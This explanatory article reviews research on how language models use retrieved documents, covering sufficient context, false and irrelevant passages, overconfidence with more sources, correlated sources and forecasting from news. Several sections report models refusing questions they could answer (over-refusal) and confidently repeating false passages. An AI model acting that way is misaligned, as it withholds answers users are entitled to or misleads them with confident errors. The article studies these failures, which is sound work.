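where $q_i$ and $d_i$ are the $i$-th numbers in the lists for the question and the passage, and $\theta$ is the angle between the two lists when they are drawn as arrows. The score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The software puts the highest-scoring passages into the prompt with the question and an instruction, and the language model writes its answer.

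*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) used a version small enough to run on a computer with 8 GB of memory. Its embedding model produces lists of 384 numbers, its retriever picks three passages, and a compressed copy of Llama 3.1 8B writes the answer. Larger systems often add a keyword search or a second model that reorders the results.

Retrieved passages leave the language model itself unchanged and become part of the context $x$ in $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of an answer given everything in the prompt. A passage that dates the opening of Bob Marley's museum to 1987 generally makes "1987" a more probable answer, and the model receives no separate signal of whether the passage is true.

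A passage's similarity to a question is also only a rough guide to its usefulness. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question asking which laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining that a mistyped address or a deleted page can cause the error is closely related to the question but doesn't name a laboratory. A retriever could plausibly give high scores to both this passage and one that contains the answer, such as the story of Room 404 at CERN.

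### When the documents hold enough to answer

Researchers had long sorted retrieved passages into relevant and irrelevant ones, which puts both passages about the 404 error in the same group. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed a sharper test in *Sufficient Context*. A context $C$ is sufficient for a question $Q$ if and only if some answer $A'$ is a plausible answer to $Q$ given the information in $C$. Otherwise the context is insufficient, because it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

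The definition lets a reader combine facts but not invent links between them. "Bob's mother was born in New York" is insufficient for a question about Bob's birthplace. It becomes sufficient if the context adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for a question about which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding a sentence about Ali's weekend train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

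The definition does not require $A'$ to be true. A travel blog that gives the wrong year for the museum, 1987, is still sufficient context, while a page that gives both 1986 and 1987, with no way to choose between them, is insufficient. The researchers deliberately left truth out so that software could apply the test before anyone knows the right answer.

To label contexts as sufficient or insufficient at scale, they used a language model as a rater. They tested it on 115 questions and contexts they had labelled by hand, choosing hard cases in which even the insufficient contexts often mentioned names from the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with 93% of the labels when given instructions and one worked example, and with 87% without the example. Checking whether the text contained the correct answer matched 81% of the labels, but this method requires knowing the answer in advance. With so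 few cases, the rater's true accuracy could be several points higher or lower.

The researchers then ran the rater on three standard sets of questions, with each context cut to at most 6,000 tokens.

| Question set | Questions used | Source of the documents | Sufficient context |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 452, on facts that can change over time | Web pages chosen by people | 77.4% |
| Musique | 500, each built from two to four simpler questions | 20 passages supplied with each question | 44.6% |
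| HotPotQA | 500, some needing several steps | Five Wikipedia passages found by a retriever | about 44% |

On two of the three sets, more than half the questions came with documents that did not contain enough information to answer them. A model may score low on such a test more because the documents were poor than because it used them poorly. If it scores high, some of its correct answers must have lacked support in the documents.

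### Fewer refusals, and more answers of both kinds

Joren and colleagues tested four models from 2024, so their results are now history. Another language model graded each response as right, wrong or an abstention. Accuracy generally rose with documents, but abstentions fell, by very different amounts:

| Model | Abstained without documents | Abstained with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
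| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Abstaining less often is fine when the documents supply the answers. Without documents, Gemini abstained on 100% of FreshQA questions, which was reasonable because the answers can change after a model's training ends. With documents, a model that abstained exactly when the context was insufficient would have abstained on 22.6% of FreshQA questions. Gemini's rate with documents was close to that, at 18.6%, assuming this figure comes from the same set.

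However, the overall rate doesn't show whether a model declines the right questions. When the researchers split the results by whether the context was sufficient, they found that all the models often answered wrongly instead of abstaining when it was insufficient. The models also got a noticeable share wrong when the context was sufficient. In some of those cases the document contradicted the benchmark's answer, and in others the model had all the facts but failed to combine them.

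The first version of the paper reported that on Musique, giving Llama 3.1 8B documents increased both its right answers, from 2.8% to 19.6%, and its wrong answers, from 20.8% to 26.8%. Abstentions fell from 76.4% to 53.6%. Selective accuracy, the share of given answers that were right, rose from 12% to 42%. A user who had to act on every answer would be much better off with the documents. But a user who loses nothing from "I don't know" and a lot from an error would get 27 errors per 100 questions instead of 21.

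On HotPotQA, the same Llama model's share of wrong answers fell slightly, from 24.2% to 22.8%. The final version of the paper replaces Llama with a Mistral model of similar size, whose share of wrong answers fell on both datasets. Ordinary retrieval evidently does not always add errors.

Rashtchian and Juan report the largest increase in wrong answers for Gemma, an open model from Google. It answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no documents and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient ones. The 10.2% is a share of all questions, while the 66.1% is a share of only those where retrieval fell short, which may be harder. But that difference can't explain the whole rise. If all of Gemma's original errors had been on questions with insufficient documents, its error rate on those questions would have been 45% on FreshQA and about 18% on Musique or HotPotQA, both below 66.1%. So whichever dataset the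 figure comes from, the insufficient documents made Gemma give wrong answers to some questions it had not got wrong before.

Joren and colleagues suggest that any context at all may raise a model's confidence and so make it more likely to answer. They collected confidence ratings to build a filter that withholds doubtful answers, and did not test this suggestion by comparing confidence with and without documents.

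The wording of the prompt is another possible explanation. It told the models to answer using only the search results, warned that some results might be irrelevant, and required the response to end with "The answer is:" followed by the answer. It did not mention declining to answer, so a model could guess without being any more confident than before. This is less of a worry for the Llama results, because the prompts for the small models offered "I don't know" both with and without documents.

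### When the documents hold part of the answer

Retrieved documents still help when they don't give a model enough context to answer a question. The leading models answered 35% to 62% of these questions correctly. With sufficient context, they gave 20% to 40% more correct answers, according to *Sufficient Context*, slides by Rashtchian, Joren and colleagues (2025) on their study.

Part of the explanation is that the models already knew many of the answers, and some questions are easy to guess, such as the yes-or-no question "Is there a total eclipse in the United States this year?" The automatic rater also made mistakes, so some contexts it labeled insufficient must have been sufficient.

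But in other cases, the document and the model's memory each supplied something the other lacked. One question asked what role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* had played in a certain television comedy. The documents named the film's actresses but not their roles in the comedy, which had to come from the model's memory. Another question asked who originally voiced the main character of the series behind the game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The context identified Walt Disney as the voice of Mickey Mouse, and the model had to infer that the game belonged to the Mickey Mouse series. Documents also helped clarify ambiguous questions. The models still got many answers right after the researchers excluded questions the models could answer without documents.

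A model can answer correctly even when the retrieved documents don't contain enough information to verify the answer. A rule that made the model abstain whenever its context was insufficient would therefore remove many right answers along with the wrong ones.

### When the documents are false

In two experiments, researchers deliberately gave models false text and found different kinds of failure. The first, *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2025), measured how the text affected the models' confidence. It tested three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on questions from HotPotQA and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The models answered each question 15 times with no context, 15 times with a correct passage, and 15 times with a plausible but misleading passage written by GPT-4.1 mini. A question counted as mostly right if more than 60%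 of the 15 answers in a condition were correct, and mostly wrong if fewer than 40% were.

For most questions, nearly all of the models' answers were right when they were given correct passages and wrong when they were given misleading ones. Without context, the results were more spread out. The misleading passages therefore made the models consistently wrong, whereas confusion alone would have scattered their answers.

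To measure confidence, the researchers used the model's logits, the raw scores that it gives to possible next tokens before it converts them to probabilities. They treated a high score as strong evidence for a token and calculated

$$\mathrm{EU} = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k+1)},$$

where $a_1,\dots,a_K$ are the $K$ highest logits. EU stands for epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge, and it falls as the scores rise. Each response has one value per token, and the researchers averaged the lowest few, so their published comparison concerns the parts of a response where the model was most certain.

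On questions where a correct passage changed the answers from mostly wrong to mostly right, the models' uncertainty fell. Where a misleading passage changed the answers from mostly right to mostly wrong, uncertainty stayed low, and for two of the three models it fell further. A model that detected the conflict between the false passage and its memory should have become less certain. Gemma 3 12B's uncertainty had the lowest and narrowest range. When asked without context who is president of the United States, Qwen 2.5 7B answered "Joe Biden", which was correct when its training ended. After it was given text saying that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, it answered "Oliver Trump" with higher logits.

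However, this uncertainty measure can fall even when the model's probabilities stay the same, because those probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If the top two logits rise from 20 and 10 to 30 and 20, and every other logit also rises by 10, each token keeps the same probability, but the measure with $K = 2$ falls from 0.063 to 0.038. A drop in the measure therefore need not mean that the model favours its answer more strongly. The repeated samples better support the claim of confident error, since a model that gets a question wrong in nearly all of 15 attempts shows little sign of uncertainty.

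The confidence result covers only questions on which the false passage misled the model, so it describes how misled models behave but not how often false passages mislead them. The prompt also required the models to answer strictly from the supplied sources, so a model that repeated a false source was following instructions. Its low uncertainty may therefore reflect confidence about what the passage says rather than about what is true. A user who wants to know what is true still gets a confident wrong answer.

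Zhou, Medina and Chawla also trained small classifiers to predict errors from a model's internal activity. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the best classifier scored an AUROC of 0.794 for Qwen 2.5 7B, against 0.591 for average token probability. The improvement is large, but the models answered from memory in these tests, so the results don't establish that such a classifier would detect errors caused by a false document.

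Fasolino altered real passages with simple rules that swapped a name, changed a number or inserted a negation. In the altered passages, for example, the Eiffel Tower was in Madrid instead of Paris, and Barack Obama "was never" the 44th president. Fasolino instructed the model to answer only from the supplied passages and to write "Not enough information" if they didn't contain the answer.

| Passages altered, of three | Previously right answers lost | Answers repeating a false detail | Abstentions |
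|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

The first column is a share of the runs that were right with unaltered text, and the others are shares of all runs. Fasolino calls the first column the fooled rate, but that name is misleading because the figure also counts runs in which the model dropped its answer and abstained. The share of answers that repeated a false detail never exceeded a quarter, and it fell when all three passages were altered, while abstentions kept rising. In more than half of the answers that repeated a false detail, the model also declined to commit to an answer. In this experiment, false documents caused visible failures more often than hidden ones.

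The experiments probably differed partly because of the quality of the false text. GPT-4.1 mini wrote fluent passages to support a particular wrong answer, whereas a rule can produce a passage that places the Eiffel Tower in "Madrid, Germany". Altering only one of three passages can also leave the others to contradict it. The kind of falsehood also mattered, as the model repeated swapped names and numbers in 15.2% of cases but repeated inserted negations in only 1.1%. The numbers warrant some caution because the experiment used one model and 37 distinct questions, and the 95% interval for the 72% figure runs from 51.5% to 92%.

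### When the documents hold nothing useful

*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether even useless documents raise a model's confidence. The study used models of about 7 billion parameters, Llama for English questions and Qwen for Chinese ones. It compared giving the models no documents, ten irrelevant ones, and one helpful document among nine irrelevant ones. For the irrelevant documents, the researchers searched for passages that resembled the question in meaning and wording but did not answer it.

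They sampled 16 answers to each question and used the agreement among those answers as one measure of confidence. They also asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage, using several different prompts. The table gives Brier scores (lower is better) for agreement and for a prompt that asked for one answer and its probability in a single reply.

| Documents | English, agreement | English, stated | Chinese, agreement | Chinese, stated |
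|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.445 | 0.250 | 0.477 |
| Ten irrelevant | 0.192 | 0.139 | 0.261 | 0.441 |
| One helpful, nine irrelevant | 0.026 | 0.208 | 0.078 | 0.119 |

With one helpful document, agreement among a model's repeated answers became an excellent predictor of accuracy. Much of the improvement comes from higher accuracy, because a model that nearly always gives the same, correct answer gets a Brier score close to zero. In this condition, the models were slightly underconfident on most types of question.

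The irrelevant documents had a mixed effect on how well confidence matched accuracy. By the agreement measure, confidence became a less reliable guide in English, while its reliability hardly changed in Chinese. The models' answers varied more, which lowered their confidence on many questions, but accuracy fell too, and the models were strongly overconfident. The stated percentages scored better than with no documents, and much better in English. This could mean that the models gave lower percentages to answers that were mostly wrong. But the scores leave out refusals, which were more common with irrelevant documents, so the improvement could also come from dropping the hardest questions.

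The refusals are as informative as the scores. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the paper's figures for precision and refusal work out as follows:

| Documents | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 57% | 3% |
| Ten irrelevant | 11% | 53% | 36% |
| One helpful, nine irrelevant | 86% | 14% | 0% |

Irrelevant near-miss documents made Qwen refuse far more often but barely reduced the number of wrong answers, because it often refused questions it could normally answer unaided. It refused 36% of those questions and got 50% wrong, up from 0% and 22% without documents. Zhou, Huang and colleagues call these unnecessary refusals over-refusal. The additional wrong answers are just as damaging and harder for a user to see. A simple rise in confidence can't explain these results, since the documents made Qwen more hesitant overall and less reliable when it did answer.

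Fasolino found a more extreme result with passages that were true but off the subject. Llama 3.1 8B abstained in all 147 runs. The same model had answered 83.7% of runs on these questions correctly from memory, so it was refusing questions whose answers it could have given. It did better with passages that the retriever had picked for the question, but not as well as from memory:

| Context | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
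|---|---|---|---|
| None, told to use its own knowledge | 83.7% | 16.3% | 0% |
| Retrieved passages, unaltered | 77.6% | 10.2% | 12.2% |
| Off-topic passages | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Retrieval lowered both the share of questions the model answered correctly and the share it answered wrongly by six percentage points, because the model declined to answer more often. When it did answer using retrieved passages, it was right 88% of the time. Asked what team Colin Kaepernick played for, it answered "San Francisco 49ers" from memory, but "Not enough information" when retrieval failed to find the answer. The comparison is not exact because the prompts differed, as only the prompt with passages could tell the model to answer from them alone. The questions were also about famous people and places, which favours answering from memory.

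### "Answer only from the context"

Fasolino's prompt instructed the model to indicate when the passages lacked the answer. The model correctly abstained on the Kaepernick question, but that abstention reflects what the passages contained, not what the model knew or how sure it was. The result is therefore not evidence that useless documents destroy a model's confidence. The fall in abstentions that Joren and colleagues found is likewise weak evidence that documents raised confidence, because their prompt set different terms for answering.

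Instructing a model to answer only from retrieved documents helps if they are a better source than the model's memory. Suppose the model follows the instruction perfectly. If the documents contain the answer to a share $s$ of questions and the model reads a share $r$ of those correctly, its accuracy is $s \times r$. If its accuracy from memory is $m$, the instruction improves accuracy only when $s \times r > m$. Fasolino's questions had a high $m$, which is why retrieval did worse than memory. For a company's internal records, or events after the model's training, $m$ is close to zero, so the instruction sacrifices almost no accuracy. False documents are a separate danger, because a model that follows the instruction perfectly will repeat errors it might have avoided by using its memory.

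When a document contradicts common knowledge, *FaithEval*, a benchmark by Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025), rewards the model for following the document. For example, one context states that wood is magnetic, and the model is marked correct for answering that a branch floats on water because it is magnetic. Other contexts have the needed evidence removed, so the right response is "unknown". One of these gives the shares of Dallas commuters who used carpools and public transport in 2015, but the question is about 2009. In another group, the documents contradict each other.

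All the prompts told the model to use only the context, and those with missing evidence told it exactly which word to write. The models did not always comply. The researchers tested 18 chat models released up to September 2024, and the best models from seven organisations had combined scores from 30% to 77%. Larger models did not necessarily do better. A high score is desirable for a system that summarises contracts or company policies, because the user wants to know what the text says. But when somebody is checking a fact on the open web, a model that follows its context this closely can give a wrong answer because of one false page.

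The instruction alone can't explain the differences between the studies. On Musique, the prompt told Llama 3.1 8B to use the documents and allowed it to say "I don't know", and the model gave both right and wrong answers. The prompt in Fasolino's off-topic test also allowed it to decline, and there it abstained every time. Fasolino's wording was somewhat stricter and his copy of the model was compressed, but the difference in the documents probably mattered more. Off-topic passages are easy to recognise as useless, whereas an insufficient Musique context may lack only one fact in a chain. Zhou, Huang and colleagues gave Qwen near-miss passages and got a mixture of refusals and errors, which fits the same explanation. If it is right, better retrieval could make some failures harder to notice, because passages that lack the answer will look more like ones that contain it.

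Models also respond differently to the same instruction. With insufficient context, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained more often than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but it gave fewer correct answers. More recent systems still vary. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 differed in calibration in the agent tests described earlier.

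## What changes as the number of sources grows?

More sources make an answer more accurate only if they contain useful information that the earlier ones lacked, but confidence often rises even when they don't. Psychologists found this in people decades ago. There is less evidence about language models, and it is mixed. When small models were given news articles before forecasting events, they got slightly better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, but their probabilities became much too high. In another experiment, pages of irrelevant text made a model more confident in solutions it had already written.

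### More information and human confidence

The best-known experiment is about horse racing. *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy* (Slovic, 1973), a talk to investment researchers, described a study of eight expert handicappers, who predict races from the horses' past results. *Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020), a blog post, quotes the talk at length. From a list of 88 facts about a horse and its record, each handicapper chose the five he would most want to know, then the 10, 20 and 40 he would use if he could have that many. The researchers gave him this data for 40 real races, with the names removed, and he predicted each race four times, with more data each time.

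On average, the handicappers were as accurate with five items as with 40, but all eight became more confident as they received more. Slovic called the flat average somewhat misleading, because three handicappers got worse, two improved and three stayed about the same. Richards Heuer, an intelligence analyst, reports in the CIA's *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999) that the handicappers were well calibrated with five items and became overconfident as they received more.

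The more data they had, the more they also changed their rankings when they judged a race a second time. Their stated confidence rose, but a confidence measure based on agreement between repeated answers, which some researchers use for language models, would have fallen.

The study's design may explain part of the result. Each handicapper received the items he valued most first, so he considered the later ones less useful. Search engines also rank their results, so the tenth page may add little for the same reason. The handicappers also went over the same race four times, which alone may have made them more confident.

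Heuer describes a similar experiment that Stuart Oskamp published in 1965. Oskamp split a man's psychological case file into four parts, each covering a period of his life, and gave them to 32 psychologists in chronological order. After each part, the psychologists answered the same 25 questions about the man's personality. Their confidence rose strongly, but their accuracy hardly improved.

Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008), in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, ran three more studies and found that confidence rose more than accuracy. The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011) gives figures for one of them, in which college football experts predicted the winners of games between unnamed teams. They started with six statistics for each team and received six more at a time:

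| Statistics per team | Right predictions | Mean confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63% | 68% | 5 |
| 30 | 67% | 79% | 12 |

The additional statistics may have helped a little, but confidence rose by 11 points and accuracy by only four.

Extra information can also make predictions worse. *The illusion of knowledge* (2007), by Hall, Ariss and Todorov, reports a betting experiment in which basketball fans earned less money when they knew the teams' names. They still believed that the names improved their predictions.

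### Why confidence rises, and when it should

Heuer's explanation for these results is that most of the information an analyst receives either adds detail about factors the analyst has already considered or concerns factors that hardly affect the judgement. Such information does little to improve accuracy, but it raises confidence because the conclusion then seems to rest on a large body of data.

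People also overestimate how much of the data they use. In one study Heuer cites, stock analysts predicted the long-term price growth of 50 securities and then said how much weight they had given each factor. The researchers used regression to find the weights that best fitted the predictions. In this and similar studies, the fitted weights described the experts' decisions better than the experts' own accounts did. The experts thought they were weighing many factors, but a few accounted for most of their judgements. Tsai and colleagues similarly suggest that people do not lower their confidence to allow for their limited ability to use additional information.

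Heuer says new information improves accuracy when it corrects the value of a factor that matters or changes the analyst's understanding of which factors matter. In his example, the rules for judging whether a military division is ready for combat are fairly well established, so the result depends mainly on how accurate and complete the data are. Political forecasts depend much more on the analyst's assumptions, and the analyst may simply fit further reports to them. He also notes that contradictory information can lower an analyst's confidence.

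In *A Little Learning*, Fischhoff and Slovic (1978) expected to find more unjustified confidence, but some of the confidence they found was justified. In their first experiment, people spent five minutes studying ten handwriting samples, half written by Americans and half by Europeans. Only one of the two groups saw labels giving each writer's continent. Both groups then classified ten new samples and stated their confidence. The researchers ran similar experiments with ulcers, share prices and horse races.

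| Task | Right without labels | Right with labels | Confidence without labels | Confidence with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | 53.3% | 77.0% | 64.5% | 74.5% |
| Ulcers | 58.5% | 76.3% | 59.9% | 70.2% |
| Share prices | 44.0% | 49.3% | 67.1% | 64.3% |
| Horse races | 39.1% | 41.5% | 65.1% | 60.3% |

For handwriting and ulcers, the labels raised both accuracy and confidence, and people who saw them were slightly underconfident. For share prices and horse races, the labels improved accuracy only slightly, and confidence was a little lower with them. People were badly overconfident about share prices and horse races whether or not they saw the labels.

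Unlike the additional racing data, the labels could teach people which features mattered. Each participant also saw only one amount of information, whereas Slovic's handicappers reconsidered the same race as they received more data. More information therefore does not always inflate confidence. The risk seems greatest when someone already has an opinion and keeps receiving relevant material that adds little.

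### When another source is new evidence

More sources can also add little because they share errors. Two newspapers may print the same agency report, or two websites may take a date from the same encyclopedia article. If the travel blog in the museum example had copied 1987 from Wikipedia, the two pages would have counted as one source for the date.

For numerical estimates, a simple formula gives the cost of shared errors. Suppose $n$ sources estimate the size of a crowd and a reader averages their figures. Each estimate has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, a measure of how widely the errors spread, and the errors of any two sources have correlation $r$. A correlation of 0 means that they are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly. If the sources do not lean high or low overall, the variance of the average is

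$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)r\bigr].$$

With $m$ independent sources, it would be $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of sources:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

Ten sources with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent ones.

| Error correlation | 3 sources | 10 sources | 100 sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
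| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

The effective number of sources never exceeds $1/r$, where $r$ is the correlation between their errors. If $r$ is 0.5, the limit is two, so going from ten sources to 100 gains almost nothing. Adding one source whose errors are unrelated to the others' would help more.

Many questions put to a chatbot are about whether a claim is true, so there is nothing to average. Here the calculation uses Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence. The rule is easiest to apply with odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each report has a likelihood ratio $L_i$, which is how much more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. For independent reports,

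$$\text{new odds} = \text{prior odds} \times L_1 \times L_2 \times \dots \times L_n.$$

Sources are independent here if, once it is known whether a claim is true or false, one source's report does not change the probability of what another will report.

Suppose a claim starts with a 20% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4. Each source asserts such a claim 60% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, so one report multiplies the odds by 3. Five independent reports multiply them by $3^5 = 243$, giving odds of 243 to 4, or a probability of about 98%. If four of the reports are copies of the first, they add no evidence, so the odds are 3 to 4 and the probability is about 43%.

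A reader may not know which reports are copies. Suppose each of the last four sources has an even chance of having copied the first and otherwise reports independently. Once the first source has made the claim, each later source repeats it with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if it is true and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is false. Each repetition therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 0.8/0.6, or 4/3.

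| Reports of the claim | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3 | 43% |
| Five, all copies of one report | 3 | 43% |
| Five, with an even chance that each later one copied the first | 9.5 | 70% |
| Five independent | 243 | 98% |

A reader who mistakes five copies for independent reports would be 98% sure of a claim that is more likely false than true.

Counting sources on each side can be even more misleading. Suppose every source must either assert the claim or deny it. A source then denies the claim 40% of the time if it is true and 80% of the time if it is false, so a denial halves the odds that the claim is true. Now suppose a reader finds five pages that assert the claim and one that independently denies it. If the five assertions are copies of one report, the claim has a 27% chance of being true. If all six reports are independent, the chance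 is 97%.

A single passage can be sufficient context for an answer, but copies of it give no further reason to think the answer is true.

### Repetition without new evidence

In the Bayesian calculation, a copy has no effect on the probability. People, however, tend to believe a statement more after seeing it repeatedly, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, participants read a set of statements and later rate the truth of those statements and some new ones. The difference between the ratings of repeated and new statements measures the effect. According to *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, the effect appears robust at ages from 5 to 80 and for material as different as trivia, news headlines, rumours and marketing claims. It also seems to occur regardless of the information's source.

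Most experiments repeat a statement no more than three times. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people trivia statements up to nine times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another. In both, the more often people had seen a statement, the more truthful they rated it.

The usual explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to process. Hassan and Barber note that ease of processing and truth often go together in ordinary life, so people learn to treat ease as a sign of truth. This can be reasonable when the repetitions come from people who checked the claim separately. In these experiments, though, the researchers supplied all the repetitions, so they gave no new reason to believe the statement.

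Someone who reads ten search results that copy one another is in much the same position as these participants. With an AI summary, the reader may see the claim fewer times, but the model that wrote the summary may have received all ten copies. Copies of an article have nearly identical embeddings, so a retriever that ranks passages only by similarity to the query will score them nearly the same. If one copy reaches the model, the others probably will too, unless the software removes duplicates.

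More false passages do not always lead to more false answers. In Fasolino's experiment, the model repeated false details less often when he altered all three passages than when he altered two. This is weak evidence about copying because the altered passages did not have to agree with one another.

### News articles and forecasts

Forecasting is a useful test of what a model does with several sources, because the sources rarely settle the question. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) tested forecasts on 500 questions whose outcomes were already known, mostly from the prediction market Polymarket. For each question, a model estimated the probability of an event. The event happened in about 15% of cases.

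The researchers collected 17.4 million news articles. For each question, the model wrote five search queries, and software found the 20 most similar articles from the 60 days before the forecast date. The model then rated their relevance, kept up to ten, summarised them and made five forecasts. Its answer was the median of the five.

The researchers tested two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Hermes 3 8B, with and without articles. They also ran a more cautious version of Qwen, which kept at most five articles and was instructed to consider how often such events happen.

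| Forecaster | Brier score | Mean forecast | AUROC | Brier score without average bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no articles | 0.159 | 33% | 0.707 | 0.127 |
| Qwen, with articles | 0.250 | 49% | 0.722 | 0.134 |
| Qwen, cautious version with articles | 0.184 | 39% | 0.744 | 0.126 |
| Hermes, no articles | 0.192 | 42% | 0.719 | 0.119 |
| Hermes, with articles | 0.226 | 48% | 0.750 | 0.117 |

AUROC rose slightly when either model read articles, meaning the forecasts better separated the events that happened from those that didn't. The articles therefore seem to have contained some useful information. But the Brier scores got worse. Qwen's mean forecast rose from 33% to 49%, although only 15% of the events happened.

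The last column separates these two effects. If $\bar p$ is the mean forecast and $\bar y$ is the share of events that happened, the Brier score can be split as

$$\mathrm{BS} = (\bar p-\bar y)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p-y).$$

The first term is the error from forecasts that are too high or too low on average, and the second is the remaining error. When Qwen reads articles, the first term rises from 0.032 to 0.116, which accounts for about nine tenths of the increase in its Brier score. For Hermes, the rise in the first term accounts for the whole increase, and the remaining error falls slightly. Reading articles about an event led the models to raise its probability far too much, but they could still separate likely events from unlikely ones.

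A developer could correct much of this by lowering every forecast, but would need to know in advance how often the events happen. Simply forecasting the 15% base rate for every question would have scored 0.127, better than any of the five uncorrected versions. Prediction-market prices on the same dates scored better still, at 0.074.

Qwen gave the event a higher probability with articles, but its forecasts were often less certain about the outcome, because 49% is closer to a coin toss than 33% is. The higher number may still alarm a user who asks whether a bank will fail.

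Lu and Zhang also found that the model's average forecast rose with the number of articles, from 20% with none to 46% with three to five. The comparison was not controlled, and questions with more coverage may differ in other ways. For example, journalists write more about events that look possible, so some of the increase may have been justified. Lu and Zhang removed duplicates only by web address, so the same agency report on five news sites could count as five articles.

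Qwen's Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.222 when it read the articles separately instead of together. It made one forecast from each article and one with no article, and the researchers took the median. Lu and Zhang attribute the improvement to removing the bias that comes from reading many documents together. The forecast made without an article may also have helped, since it would usually be lower than the others. Qwen still did better with no articles at all.

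The cautious version of Qwen scored 0.184, but it had fewer articles and different instructions, so the result does not show how much either change helped. Labelling the same articles as from major news agencies or obscure websites barely changed the forecasts.

In some ordinary runs, Qwen made bad errors because genuine news suggested the wrong answer. One case involved a reported letter of apology from Volodymyr Zelensky to Donald Trump. Lu and Zhang suggest that the model treats any article on the subject as strong evidence. In the Bayesian calculation, this would be like giving each report a likelihood ratio of 3 when the correct ratio is 1.1. Five reports would then multiply the odds by 243 instead of about 1.6.

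These models are small by 2026 standards, so their results are poor evidence of how the strongest models use news. Lu and Zhang, whose system follows one by Halawi and colleagues, cite that team's finding that such forecasters can approach the accuracy of human crowds. Retrieval may therefore work much better with a more capable model or a better way of combining articles.

### When more sources mean more text

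Adding ten articles changes the evidence and lengthens the context. To study length separately, researchers can add text unrelated to the question. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put passages from Shakespeare's plays before mathematics and science problems. They tested five reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The 400 mathematics problems were at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the science questions were at graduate level.

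| Model | Maths, problem alone | Maths, with Shakespeare | Change in length of reasoning, maths | Science, problem alone | Science, with Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | −43% | 85.1% | 82.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | −32% | 84.1% | 82.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | −51% | 78.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | −14% | 89.6% | 89.6% |
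| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | −21% | 81.6% | 78.0% |

All five models reasoned for less time and solved fewer mathematics problems when the context included Shakespeare. On the science questions, gpt-oss-120b lost 21 points, while Gemini lost none.

Shorter reasoning does not always reduce accuracy. When Gemini had already answered one unrelated science question in the same conversation, its reasoning on the next was 74% shorter, but its accuracy fell by less than one point. In further tests with Gemma and gpt-oss-120b, adding Shakespeare reduced accuracy mainly on medium and hard mathematics problems. On easy problems, the models may have been reasoning more than they needed to before Shakespeare was added.

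The researchers looked for signs that the plays had confused the models and found none. The models briefly described the passage as irrelevant and then continued with the problem. Most of the reduction in reasoning came after a model had found a possible answer. For Qwen 3 32B on MATH-500, an easier set of mathematics problems, the reasoning was 12.4% shorter before the first possible answer and 36.1% shorter after it, because the model did less checking.

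To rule out differences in the solutions themselves, the researchers took reasoning that Qwen had written after reading irrelevant text, removed the last 64 tokens, and had the model write 64 new ones with different amounts of Shakespeare in the context. The model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens in 21% of cases without Shakespeare and 46% with 16,000 tokens of it. Words that often begin a check also became rarer, with "wait" falling from 11% of cases to 5% and "but" from 46% to 20%.

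The researchers used the same method to measure stated confidence. They cut off the end of each solution and asked Qwen how confident it was in the part that remained. The table gives the share of partial solutions that received the highest confidence rating:

| How the model wrote the solution | Rated with no added text | Rated after 128 tokens of Shakespeare | Rated after 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
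| Problem alone | 62.0% | 68.0% | 90.4% |
| After reading Shakespeare | 41.2% | 48.2% | 85.4% |
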